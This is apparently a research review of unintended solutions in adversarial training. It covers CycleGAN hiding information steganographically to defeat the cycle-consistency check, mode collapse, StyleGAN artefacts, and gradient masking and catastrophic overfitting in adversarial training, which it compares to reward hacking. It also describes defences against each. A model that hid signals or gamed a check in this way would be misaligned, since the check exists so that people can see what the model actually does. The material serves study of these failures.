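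This objective closely resembles the cycle loss, $\|G(F(x)) - x\|$, because both involve finding a map that makes $G$ produce a particular photograph. Chu and colleagues describe CycleGAN's training as a continual adversarial attack on $G$, with $F$ learning to generate the attacking maps. Unlike the target of an ordinary attack, $G$ is trained to make the attack succeed, because it shares the cycle loss with $F$. As training went on, the researchers needed ever smaller changes to steer $G$ to a chosen photograph. Dharna and colleagues class the case as collusion for this reason.

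Networks that hide information can still learn real translation, as the accuracy on street scenes shows, but the hiding weakens the check that the cycle loss was meant to provide. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) gives an example in which CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly, so the wrong labels didn't show up in the reconstruction error.

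### How much a faint signal could carry

A rough calculation shows how much room such a signal has. Zhu and colleagues trained on colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes $256 \times 256 \times 3 = 196{,}608$ values in total. If each value may stay the same or shift by one level up or down, it has three options and can carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. The whole image can then carry

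$$196{,}608 \times \log_2 3 \approx 311{,}600 \text{ bits},$$

or about 39 kilobytes. A receiver wouldn't even need the unaltered map to read the message. A shift of at most one level is enough to give almost any value a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by three, and the remainders can spell out the message.

The photograph takes up 197 kilobytes uncompressed, about five times this capacity. Ordinary compression can often shrink photographs by more than that with little visible loss, so a good approximation of the whole photograph could fit. *Style as Cover* (2026) describes a similar, earlier result by Baluja, who trained networks to embed a full-colour image in another of the same resolution.

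The 39 kilobytes are an upper bound on what shifts of one level could hide in a saved image, not a measurement of what CycleGAN hid. The generators would reach that bound only if they used every colour value perfectly, and there is no evidence that they did. Shifts of two or three levels would have a higher bound. Bashkirova and colleagues note that the amount of information hidden in a generated image can't be measured directly, because the signal can't be separated from the rest of the image.

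### Blocking the signal with noise

The hidden signal is fragile, so one defence is to damage it during training. Bashkirova and colleagues added random noise to each translated image before passing it to the other generator. A signal that the noise destroys doesn't lower the cycle loss, so training is less likely to produce one.

They also tried a new "guess discriminator", which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator might miss the hidden signal because it never receives a real and a generated image with the same content. It isn't obvious why the new discriminator should discourage hiding, since a perfect hidden code would also produce convincing reconstructions. In these runs, the researchers also cut the weight of the cycle loss from 10 to between 1 and 2, which reduces the reward for exact reconstruction,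 so their results don't isolate the effect of the new discriminator.

To test how much the reconstructions relied on hidden information, the researchers translated street scenes from a video game into label maps, then replaced every pixel with the nearest official label colour to remove faint variations. The resulting rise in reconstruction error is the "honesty gap" in the table. Noise sensitivity measures how much the reconstruction changes when noise of increasing strength is added to the translated image. Lower values are better for both measures.

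| Training method | Honesty gap, street scenes | Noise sensitivity, street scenes | Honesty gap, aerial photographs | Noise sensitivity, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| With added noise | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |

Both defences substantially reduced the honesty gap on both tasks. Adding noise also cut noise sensitivity by 79% on street scenes but only 12% on aerial photographs, the task where Chu and colleagues had studied the signal.

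The translations improved only slightly. Accuracy on the street labels rose from 22.6% to 24.0% with noise and to 23.7% with the guess discriminator, while a system trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. Hiding was evidently not the main reason for the wrong labels. A small honesty gap also does not guarantee a good translation. UNIT, another translation method in the comparison, had a gap of 6.4 on street scenes, smaller than with either defence, but its labels were only 7.5% accurate.

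The training data contained no white and green truck. When given one, the CycleGAN with the guess discriminator, which makes information harder to hide, labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building. The labels were still wrong, but the information was now visible in the label map, and the reconstruction looked roughly like the truck.

### Giving the extra information its own channel

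Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue. $F$ could store the missing details there, so $G$ would have less need to amplify tiny variations in the visible image.

In *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018), Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues built a system on a similar principle, though mainly to get more varied output. It produces a separate code with each translated image, describing what the image leaves out, and the generator that translates the image back receives both. An additional discriminator trains the codes to look like random draws from a bell curve, so users can feed in random codes and turn one outline of a shoe into many different shoes. The separate code removes the need to hide information in the image, but doesn't prevent it.

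*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a separate channel with noise. It deals with details that exist in only one of the two collections, such as place names on maps. A generator that turns maps into satellite images can hide the names in the image so that the other generator can restore them. A generator that turns satellite images into maps may also add made-up names, because its discriminator was trained on maps that have them.

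In StegoGAN, a small network learns which internal features of a map have no counterpart in satellite images. The system leaves these features out of the generated image and passes them directly to the generator that restores the map. It also adds faint noise to the image to block hidden signals. In Wu and colleagues' examples, other translators added false place names to maps and tumours to brain scans, but StegoGAN did not.

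### Filtering images of cell nuclei

*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) studied a practical harm of the hidden signal. The researchers wanted to train a network to find cell nuclei in microscope images, which normally requires experts to outline thousands of nuclei by hand. Instead, they drew masks of random ellipses and used CycleGAN to turn them into realistic microscope images, so that each image would come with its outlines. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the other generator recovered the full mask from it almost perfectly. A network trained on such data learns to detect nuclei where the image shows none.

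In this case, the generators could have recovered the masks without hiding anything, because a microscope image can easily show every nucleus in a mask. The lack of a one-to-one correspondence therefore doesn't explain the hiding. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator hardly reacts to missing nuclei, because an image with fewer of them looks just as real. Bashkirova and colleagues also found signs of hiding in a task with a one-to-one solution, translating images of one computer-generated actor into images of another performing the same actions. Adding noise during training reduced noise sensitivity there from 6.5 to 1.1. A mismatch in detail makes exact reconstruction impossible without hiding, but networks may also hide information when reconstruction doesn't require it.

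To remove the signal, Utz and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from coarse to fine. They deleted the finer half of the patterns before passing the image to the other generator, but gave the discriminators the unfiltered image. They then trained a segmentation network, which outlines each nucleus, on the generated images and the recovered masks, and tested it on real microscope images.

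The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported nuclei that are real) and recall (the share of real nuclei that the network finds). When a match required an overlap of at least 0.5 (the shared area divided by the combined area), filtering raised F1 from 68.6% to 74.0%. When it required at least 0.75, F1 rose from 43.3% to 67.4%. At the 0.5 threshold, precision rose from 74.3% to 94.0%, while recall fell slightly, from 63.7% to 61.1%. This pattern would be expected if the training data contained fewer outlines of invisible nuclei.

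A denoising network used instead of the filter did about as well at the looser threshold, with an F1 of 74.7%, but reached only 62.4% at the stricter one. Adding noise gave 50.3% and 44.5%, and the results varied very widely across the three runs, probably because the noise made training less stable. On a more uniform set of nuclei, where Utz and colleagues saw less hiding to begin with, filtering raised F1 only from 92.1% to 94.1% at the looser threshold and from 77.3% to 85.7% at the stricter one.

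### Unpaired translation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CycleGAN. *Where the Cost Falls* (2026) credits it with establishing the dominant approach to unpaired translation, but warns that fine details such as texture can still change during translation. *SAGE-GAN* (2026) applies it to images of nanoparticles, and *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) discusses its use in medical imaging.

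One alternative to the cycle loss is contrastive learning, which *Experts-Guided Unbalanced Optimal Transport for ISP Learning from Unpaired and/or Paired Data* (2025) lists among several families of methods. A contrastive method trains the generator so that each patch of the output matches the corresponding patch of the input better than it matches other patches. No second generator has to rebuild the whole input, which removes the particular pressure that Chu and colleagues identified.

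No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured hidden signals in current translators of either kind. Systems that keep the cycle loss without precautions still reward the generators for hiding information.

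## Image generators that satisfy the discriminator in unplanned ways

CycleGAN's generators hid information because their loss required exact reconstruction. An ordinary GAN's loss has no such requirement, so its generator only has to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Researchers have still found two kinds of unplanned solution. Many generators produce much less variety than their training data contain. Some also develop internal mechanisms that leave blobs in the images or fix details such as hair at particular pixel positions.

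### Chasing one mode at a time

A mode is a peak of a distribution, meaning a kind of example that is common in the data. In a set of handwritten digit images, for instance, the sevens form a mode. In mode collapse, a generator produces only a small part of the variety in its training data. In the worst case, it produces nearly the same image for every noise input.

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) reproduced this in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* on a problem small enough to plot. Their data were points on a plane, grouped in eight tight Gaussian clusters around a circle. A successful generator would spread its points over all eight. The standard GAN never had a substantial share of its points in more than one cluster at a time, and it kept moving from cluster to cluster around the circle without settling.

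Mode collapse happens because the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the point rated most likely to be real. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so this gives the best average score, and every generator update is a small step towards it. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, and the generator moves to whichever point is now most convincing. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which two players who keep adjusting to each other can go round in circles forever.

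The best possible discriminator would expose a collapsed generator much better than the current one does. To get closer to this ideal, the researchers simulated $K$ further discriminator updates before each generator update, a method they call unrolling. Let $f$ be the GAN objective, $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ the parameters of the two networks, and $\theta_D^K$ the discriminator's parameters after the simulated updates. The generator then trains to lower

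$$f_K(\theta_G, \theta_D) = f\big(\theta_G,\; \theta_D^K(\theta_G, \theta_D)\big).$$

Because $\theta_D^K$ depends on $\theta_G$, the gradient includes the discriminator's likely reaction to a change in the generator, much as LOLA's updates include the opponent's next learning step. The generator now gains less by concentrating on one point, since the simulated discriminator has already begun to reject it. The real discriminator takes only one ordinary step.

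With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread its points over all eight clusters. In this small problem, the benefit seems to have come mainly from training against a better-trained discriminator. When the researchers blocked the part of the gradient that represents the discriminator's reaction, training still became stable at three simulated updates, the same number as with the full gradient. The blocked part mattered when they undertrained the discriminator by giving the generator five updates for each of the discriminator's. Training then needed five simulated updates with the full gradient and ten without that part.

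Metz and colleagues also built a dataset with 1,000 modes by placing three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of one image. With a deliberately small discriminator, a standard GAN produced only about 31 of the 1,000 combinations in 25,600 samples. Unrolling with ten simulated updates raised this to about 327. With a discriminator twice as wide, the GAN produced 628 combinations without unrolling and 817 with it. Networks of a more usual size covered all 1,000 without unrolling, so collapse is not inevitable. Unrolling also increases the computation for each training step in proportion to the number of simulated updates.

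People can easily miss a lack of variety in generated images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, samples from GANs trained with and without unrolling looked about equally good and varied. The researchers then took training images and searched for the noise input that came closest to reproducing each one. Of the four versions of the GAN they compared, the one without unrolling gave the closest match for fewer than 1% of the images, and the one with ten simulated updates did so for 61%. Dropping modes can even make samples look better, because the generator can devote its capacity to the most typical images.

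### What a limited discriminator can't detect

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator's images can lack variety even when it is not cycling between modes and training appears to have succeeded. Their result concerns the support of the generated distribution, meaning the set of images the generator can produce.

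Take the real distribution $\mu$ and draw $m$ images from it at random. Let $\hat\mu$ be the distribution that only ever produces those $m$ images, each equally often. Now consider all discriminators of a given design with $p$ parameters. There is a constant $c$ such that if

$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$, none of these discriminators can score more than $\epsilon$ better at telling $\mu$ from $\hat\mu$ than one that always answers 1/2. Here $\Delta$ limits the size of the payoff, $L$ limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters, and $L_\phi$ limits how fast the payoff changes with that output. Apart from the logarithm, the number of images needed to satisfy the discriminator grows only in proportion to $p$.

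For a fixed discriminator, the average score on $m$ random images is close to the average over the whole distribution, and the chance of an error larger than $\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $m\epsilon^2$ grows. The two averages must be close for every discriminator at once, and there are infinitely many. But a small change in the parameters barely changes the output, so it is enough to check a finite grid of discriminators, whose size grows exponentially with the number of parameters $p$. Once $m$ exceeds roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ times a logarithm, the chance of an error for one discriminator is negligible even after it is multiplied by the size of the grid.

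The ideal result in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper avoids this problem by assuming a discriminator of unlimited capacity, which could memorise the $m$ images and recognise each one. Arora and colleagues show that a Gaussian and a finite sample from it are as far apart as two distributions can be under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure used in that result. More real images don't help a limited discriminator, because it lacks the capacity to use them. The generator doesn't have to memorise its training data either, since the $m$ images can all be new.

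Low variety can also be stable. Arora and colleagues showed that a mixture of roughly $p$ generators (again ignoring a logarithm and a factor of $1/\epsilon^2$) and a discriminator that always outputs 1/2 can form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing. Each generator may produce little more than one image.

The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. The number of images involved is also large. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the ratio $p/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million images, before including the constant and the logarithm. Finding out how much variety real GANs produce therefore required measuring it.

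### Counting images with the birthday paradox

In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though a year has 365 days. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same effect to estimate the size of a generator's support. If a generator produces $N$ images equally often, the chance of at least one duplicate in a batch of $s$ images is approximately

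$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)}.$$

If a generator can produce $N$ distinct images, a batch of $s$ images is likely to contain duplicates once $s$ reaches about $\sqrt{N}$. So if batches of $s$ images often contain duplicates, the generator can produce on the order of $s^2$ distinct images.

A generator's outputs vary continuously, so two are almost never identical in every pixel. Arora and Zhang therefore looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person judged whether any pair showed the same image. The researchers repeated this with new batches.

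Researchers tested several GANs trained on CelebA, just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, a widely used early design, at least half of the batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate. This points to about $400^2 = 160{,}000$ distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. If the probability of a duplicate is exactly one half, the birthday-problem formula gives 115,000 distinct faces and predicts duplicates in 83% of batches of 640. The observed figure was 90%, which is fairly close. The closest training photographs were clearly different from the duplicated faces, so the generator had not simply memorised its data.

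ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to noise inputs, needed batches of 1,000 before duplicates became likely, which suggests it could produce about a million distinct faces. Stacked GAN, another design, was tested on CIFAR-10 one class at a time. It needed batches of 500 for birds and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. A batch size of 50 suggests about 2,500 distinct images, less than half the 6,000 photographs in each class.

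A better quality score didn't guarantee more variety. Arora and colleagues had combined several generators and discriminators into one system. With five of each, it scored 7.72 on a standard measure of image quality on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.16 for DCGAN alone. In the birthday test on faces, a mixture of three still produced duplicates in batches of about 400, as a single DCGAN did.

Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with eight discriminators of increasing width to check the link between image variety and discriminator size. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. This fits the theorem, but the researchers call it a crude first test. A larger discriminator can also improve training in other ways, so the trend doesn't establish that limited capacity caused the low variety.

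*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the test's birthday calculation assumes all images are equally likely. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself, a batch of 20 would probably contain a duplicate even though the generator's support was enormous. Arora and Zhang reply that favouring a few images so heavily would itself be a failure of training. The program may also miss duplicates, in which case the true support is smaller than the estimate. The researchers argued that the results were low based on the intuition that human faces vary far more, without comparing the results with batches of real photographs.

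The test also depends on image quality. Samples from variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator trained without a discriminator, were too blurry for a person to judge, so the test couldn't show whether GANs are worse in this respect. In a GAN trained on pictures of bedrooms, the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern. These corrupted images made up 43 of 900 samples.

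*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human judge with a face-recognition network and estimated a support of about 60,000, three times its training set of 20,000. The network tests whether two pictures show the same face rather than whether the pictures are nearly identical, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Arora and Zhang's.

Researchers still use GANs for scientific and medical imaging, where missing variety remains a practical concern. In medicine, a generator could drop the rare cases that matter most, and looking at samples is a poor way to notice that they are missing.

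### Droplets that carry signal strength

StyleGAN, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2018, produced some of the most realistic faces of its time, but most of its images contained a blob that looked like a drop of water. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) examined the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The blob first appeared in maps of about 64 by 64 values and grew stronger in later layers. It was present in the maps even when it wasn't visible in the finished image.

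Karras and colleagues traced the droplet-like blobs in StyleGAN's images to a normalisation step. StyleGAN adjusts each feature map to a standard mean and spread, then rescales it according to the image's style. This keeps the numbers in a workable range, but it also erases information about how strong the feature maps were relative to each other. The researchers proposed that the generator had found a way to get this information past the normalisation.

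A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a map has $n = 4{,}096$ values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network adds a spike of height $h$ at one position. The standard deviation of the whole map rises to about $\sqrt{1 + h^2/n}$. Normalisation divides everything by this number, so the rest of the map ends up with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + h^2/n}}.$$

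A spike of about 111 halves the strength of the rest of the map. By changing the spike's height, the network can control that strength, which normalisation was supposed to hold constant. The spike would pass information to later layers of the same network, whereas CycleGAN's hidden signal passed it from one network to another.

When the researchers removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared and image quality improved slightly, but users could no longer combine the coarse features of one image with the fine details of another. Karras and colleagues therefore replaced the normalisation with demodulation, which estimates how much a layer's weights would amplify a typical input and scales the weights down to compensate. The estimate doesn't depend on the actual contents of a feature map, so a spike in the map no longer affects the scaling. This version, part of StyleGAN2, produced no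 droplets and still let users combine images.

The removal test shows that the droplets depended on normalisation, but it doesn't directly show that their function was to carry signal strength. Better evidence for that function comes from the roughly one image in a thousand in which the droplet failed to form. In the published example, the facial features became too strong in the next layers, several stray droplets appeared, and the image was badly corrupted, so the generator evidently relied on the droplet. A more direct test would be to change the height of the spike in a trained network and measure the effect on the rest of the map, but Karras and colleagues don't report one.

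Other work suggests that normalisation isn't the whole cause. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) attributes the artefacts to the architecture selectively amplifying some internal values, and notes that they don't occur in style-transfer networks that use the same normalisation on its own. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports similar droplets in an image translator with this normalisation. Its remedy keeps the normalisation but limits the numbers that rescale the map afterwards.

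Karras and colleagues found it puzzling that the discriminator had not eliminated such a consistent flaw. The corrupted images suggest a reason. A small droplet makes an image somewhat easier for the discriminator to reject, but losing control of signal strength ruins the entire face and makes rejection far easier. Gradient descent changes the generator in small steps, and a step that slightly weakened the droplet may have made the images worse overall. No experiment has tested this explanation.

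### Details that stuck to the pixel grid

The same 2019 paper described another fault. When a generated face turned, its teeth or eyes could stay in place and then jump to a new position. The researchers blamed progressive growing, which starts training at low resolution and later adds layers for finer detail. They dropped this method from StyleGAN2, but the problem persisted.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) showed in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* that StyleGAN2 attached much of an animal's fur to fixed pixel positions rather than to the animal. They averaged many slightly different versions of one generated image. If the fur moved with the animal's body, the average should have been evenly blurred, but much of the fur stayed sharp.

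To place details in this way, a layer needs information about position in the image, which nobody had meant to provide. Karras and colleagues identified several accidental sources. One is the zeros that networks usually fill in beyond the image's border. *InfinityGAN* (2021) also found that this padding makes a generator's pixels depend on their position, and removed the padding. Another source is the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds to each pixel.

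The hardest source of position information to remove is aliasing, in which detail too fine for a pixel grid turns into a false pattern that depends on the grid. Enlarging an image from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 pixels by copying each pixel leaves visible blocks, which a network can use to distinguish even positions from odd ones. Each doubling reveals another binary digit of the position, and together the digits give the exact coordinates. Smoother enlargement makes these clues fainter, but training can amplify them. Aliasing also arises when a layer applies a sharp function to each value, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

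The researchers rebuilt the generator in steps. At each step, they shifted its input by a random amount and checked whether the output shifted with it. They measured how closely it did in decibels, where each additional 10 means a tenfold smaller squared error, and considered anything above about 50 high quality. FID is a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. The table gives the results for faces at 256 by 256 pixels, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

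| Change to the generator | FID | Shift score (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can be shifted | 4.79 | 16.2 |
| Remove the noise inputs | 4.54 | 15.8 |
| Simplify the generator | 5.21 | 19.5 |
| Add margins around the image and better enlargement filters | 6.02 | 24.6 |
| Filter the output of the sharp functions | 6.35 | 30.6 |
| Filter more strongly in all but the last layers | 4.78 | 43.9 |
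| Let the network shift and rotate its input for each image | 4.64 | 45.2 |
| Adapt the filters to each layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.0 |

Removing the noise alone didn't help, because the network still had other sources of positional information. The researchers had to remove every source at once to stop the network from using position. When they put the noise back into the finished generator, the score fell from 63.0 to 24.5. Halfway through the redesign, FID was considerably worse than at the start, so a team that judged each step by FID alone might well have given up.

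This explanation has stronger support than the one for the droplets, because the researchers measured the dependence on position directly and it fell as they removed the proposed causes. In their videos of the finished network, StyleGAN3, hair and skin moved with the face. Some of the network's feature maps now also contained coordinate systems that nobody had specified. These followed the surfaces of objects, which let the network attach details to them. At full resolution, training StyleGAN3-T took 42% more computing time than StyleGAN2.

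The discriminator was unlikely to prevent this fault because it evaluates one still image at a time. A face with hair in a plausible place looks real, and the problem shows only when several related images appear in sequence. FID doesn't measure consistency across a sequence either, which is why StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 score about equally well on it.

Karras and colleagues left the discriminator unchanged, and in the networks they trained on a standard set of aligned portraits, the teeth still don't move correctly when the head turns. The researchers suspect that the discriminator gives higher scores to images with the front teeth at certain pixels. If so, changing the generator can't solve the problem. They suggest making the discriminator independent of position too, but did not test this.

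## Classifiers that beat only the attacker they trained against

The adversaries in the earlier experiments were networks with their own parameters, but people who train image classifiers to withstand attack usually use something simpler, a short calculation that alters each training image so that the classifier gets it wrong. The calculation uses the classifier's own gradient, so changing the classifier also changes the attack. Researchers found that training could lower the loss by weakening the attack, which left the classifier almost defenceless against a more thorough one. In a separate experiment, a text encoder hid writers' race, age and gender from the adversary it trained with, but new classifiers of the same design as that adversary recovered some of this information.

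### One-step and multi-step attacks

Suppose an attacker may change each colour value of an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. Training a classifier with parameters $\theta$ against the worst such change $\delta$ is a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $J$ is the classifier's loss, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Solving the inner maximisation exactly would take far too long. The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, approximates it with a single gradient:

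$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss, and the attack moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were exactly linear within the allowed range, no attack limited to that range could raise it more. The 2014 paper argued that ordinary networks are close enough to linear for this to work. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

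A multi-step attack takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and cuts back any change that exceeds $\epsilon$. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), often run from several random starting points. It can follow a curved loss where a single step can't, but training with $N$ steps is about $N$ times slower than ordinary training.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used one-step attacks to save computation when training a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The main attack pushed each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels, the trained classifier got 73.9% of the altered images right, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary one, and it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered images.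 But against the multi-step version of the same attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, barely above the ordinary classifier's 0.7%.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier against the fast gradient sign method. It classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 88.7% of images in which the attack had changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Robustness can't explain the higher accuracy on altered images, because an attack should never make images easier to classify.

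The attack's formula contains the correct label $y$, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. The researchers believe that the classifier learned to recognise these simple, predictable patterns, and they named the effect label leaking. It vanished with attacks that don't use the correct label. It also vanished with multi-step attacks, probably because their patterns are more varied. The researchers therefore advised testing classifiers with attacks that use the network's own prediction instead of the correct label.

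The effect had gone unnoticed in earlier work. When the researchers re-examined the 2014 paper's handwritten-digit classifier, they found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than that, so overall accuracy still fell.

### How a bent loss curve misdirects the attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposed an explanation for the failure of the main classifier, which label leaking doesn't explain because the training attack didn't use the correct label. Replacing the inner maximum with a one-step attack allows two very different solutions with a low training loss. The classifier can become robust, so that no allowed change raises its loss much. Or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there no longer points towards the harmful changes. The paper calls this second solution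 a degenerate minimum.

An invented example, in which the image is a single number, shows how little the loss has to bend. The attacker may shift the number by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The table gives the loss at seven values of $\delta$, and the loss is linear between them.

| Shift $\delta$ | −1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before bending | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
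| Loss after bending | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Before the loss curve is bent, its slope at 0 is +1, so the one-step attack moves to $\delta = 1$ and finds the worst case, a loss of 2.2. Bending moves no point on the curve by more than 0.15, but it changes the slope at 0 to −2, so the attack moves to $\delta = -1$, where the loss is only 0.2. The training loss falls from 2.2 to 0.2, but the input at $\delta = 1$ is as harmful as before.

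An attack can avoid the bend by starting somewhere else. At −0.5 the slope is still +1, and a full step from there reaches 0.5, where the loss is 1.7. A multi-step attack that starts at 0.3 and takes steps of 0.25 reaches the worst case in three steps.

Tramèr and colleagues tried a similar random start on the ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The ordinary one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of images. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised this to 64.8%, with the same limit on the total change. An attack with two gradient steps and no random start caused errors on only 58.3%. The gradient at the image itself was worse than a random direction for finding changes that cause errors. Its average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in an ordinary classifier, so the gradient had not vanished.

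Attackers could also do better by ignoring the classifier's gradient. Images altered using a different, undefended network caused errors in 36.3% of cases, compared with 26.6% for images altered using the classifier's own gradient. Normally, attacks are more successful when the attacker has full access to the network. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence hides the useful gradient without removing the weakness.

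The team compared the degenerate minimum to reward hacking. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds images to the training data that were altered using other, frozen networks, whose gradients the classifier can't influence. In one type of network, this reduced the worst error rate from 34.5% to 27.0% under attacks transferred from unfamiliar networks. Multi-step attacks computed on the classifier itself still succeeded.

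### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can produce real robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels and tested them with a 50-step attack from ten random starts. Small differences in the training attack determined whether the classifier was robust at all.

| Attack during training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under multi-step attack |
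|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8 levels from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 levels from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 levels from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In the failed runs, accuracy under the multi-step attack rose at first and then suddenly dropped to zero, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training early preserved some robustness but gave up a good deal of ordinary accuracy.

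*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse, measured on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under the multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

The researchers also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a randomly shifted copy. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that neighbourhood and about 0 if the gradients' directions are unrelated. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Randomly initialised networks have high alignment, which explains why the one-step attack works well early in training.

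A network with only four filters (learned patterns that slide across the image) collapsed in the same way, and the researchers traced the cause to one filter. It had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many of the network's internal units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse. In deep networks, the researchers couldn't identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

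Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, which keeps it in a region where the linear approximation is better. Consistent with this, shortening the step from 8 to 7 levels without any randomness gave 45.4% accuracy under attack, about the same as a random start. Wong and colleagues had thought that a random start helped by giving the classifier examples from the whole range of allowed changes, since a step from the original image moves every value to its limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with a multi-step attack restricted to changes at the limit. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the unrestricted version, so variety made no difference. A random start stopped working for larger changes, and accuracy fell to 0% at a limit of 10 levels.

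### Fixes and their reliability in 2025 and 2026

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the loss:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\; \nabla_x J(x+\eta,y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the allowed range. It prevented the collapse even at 32 brightness levels, but made one-step training about three times slower. Many cheaper fixes followed. *SORA* (2026) groups them by approach, including random noise, penalties on the loss, and step sizes that adapt during training.

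Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-number example. A few of these images appear before the collapse, and the paper proposes a penalty to suppress them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed classifier has lost almost all the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) relates the collapse to backdoors, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. This resembles label leaking, where the attack's pattern revealed the correct label.

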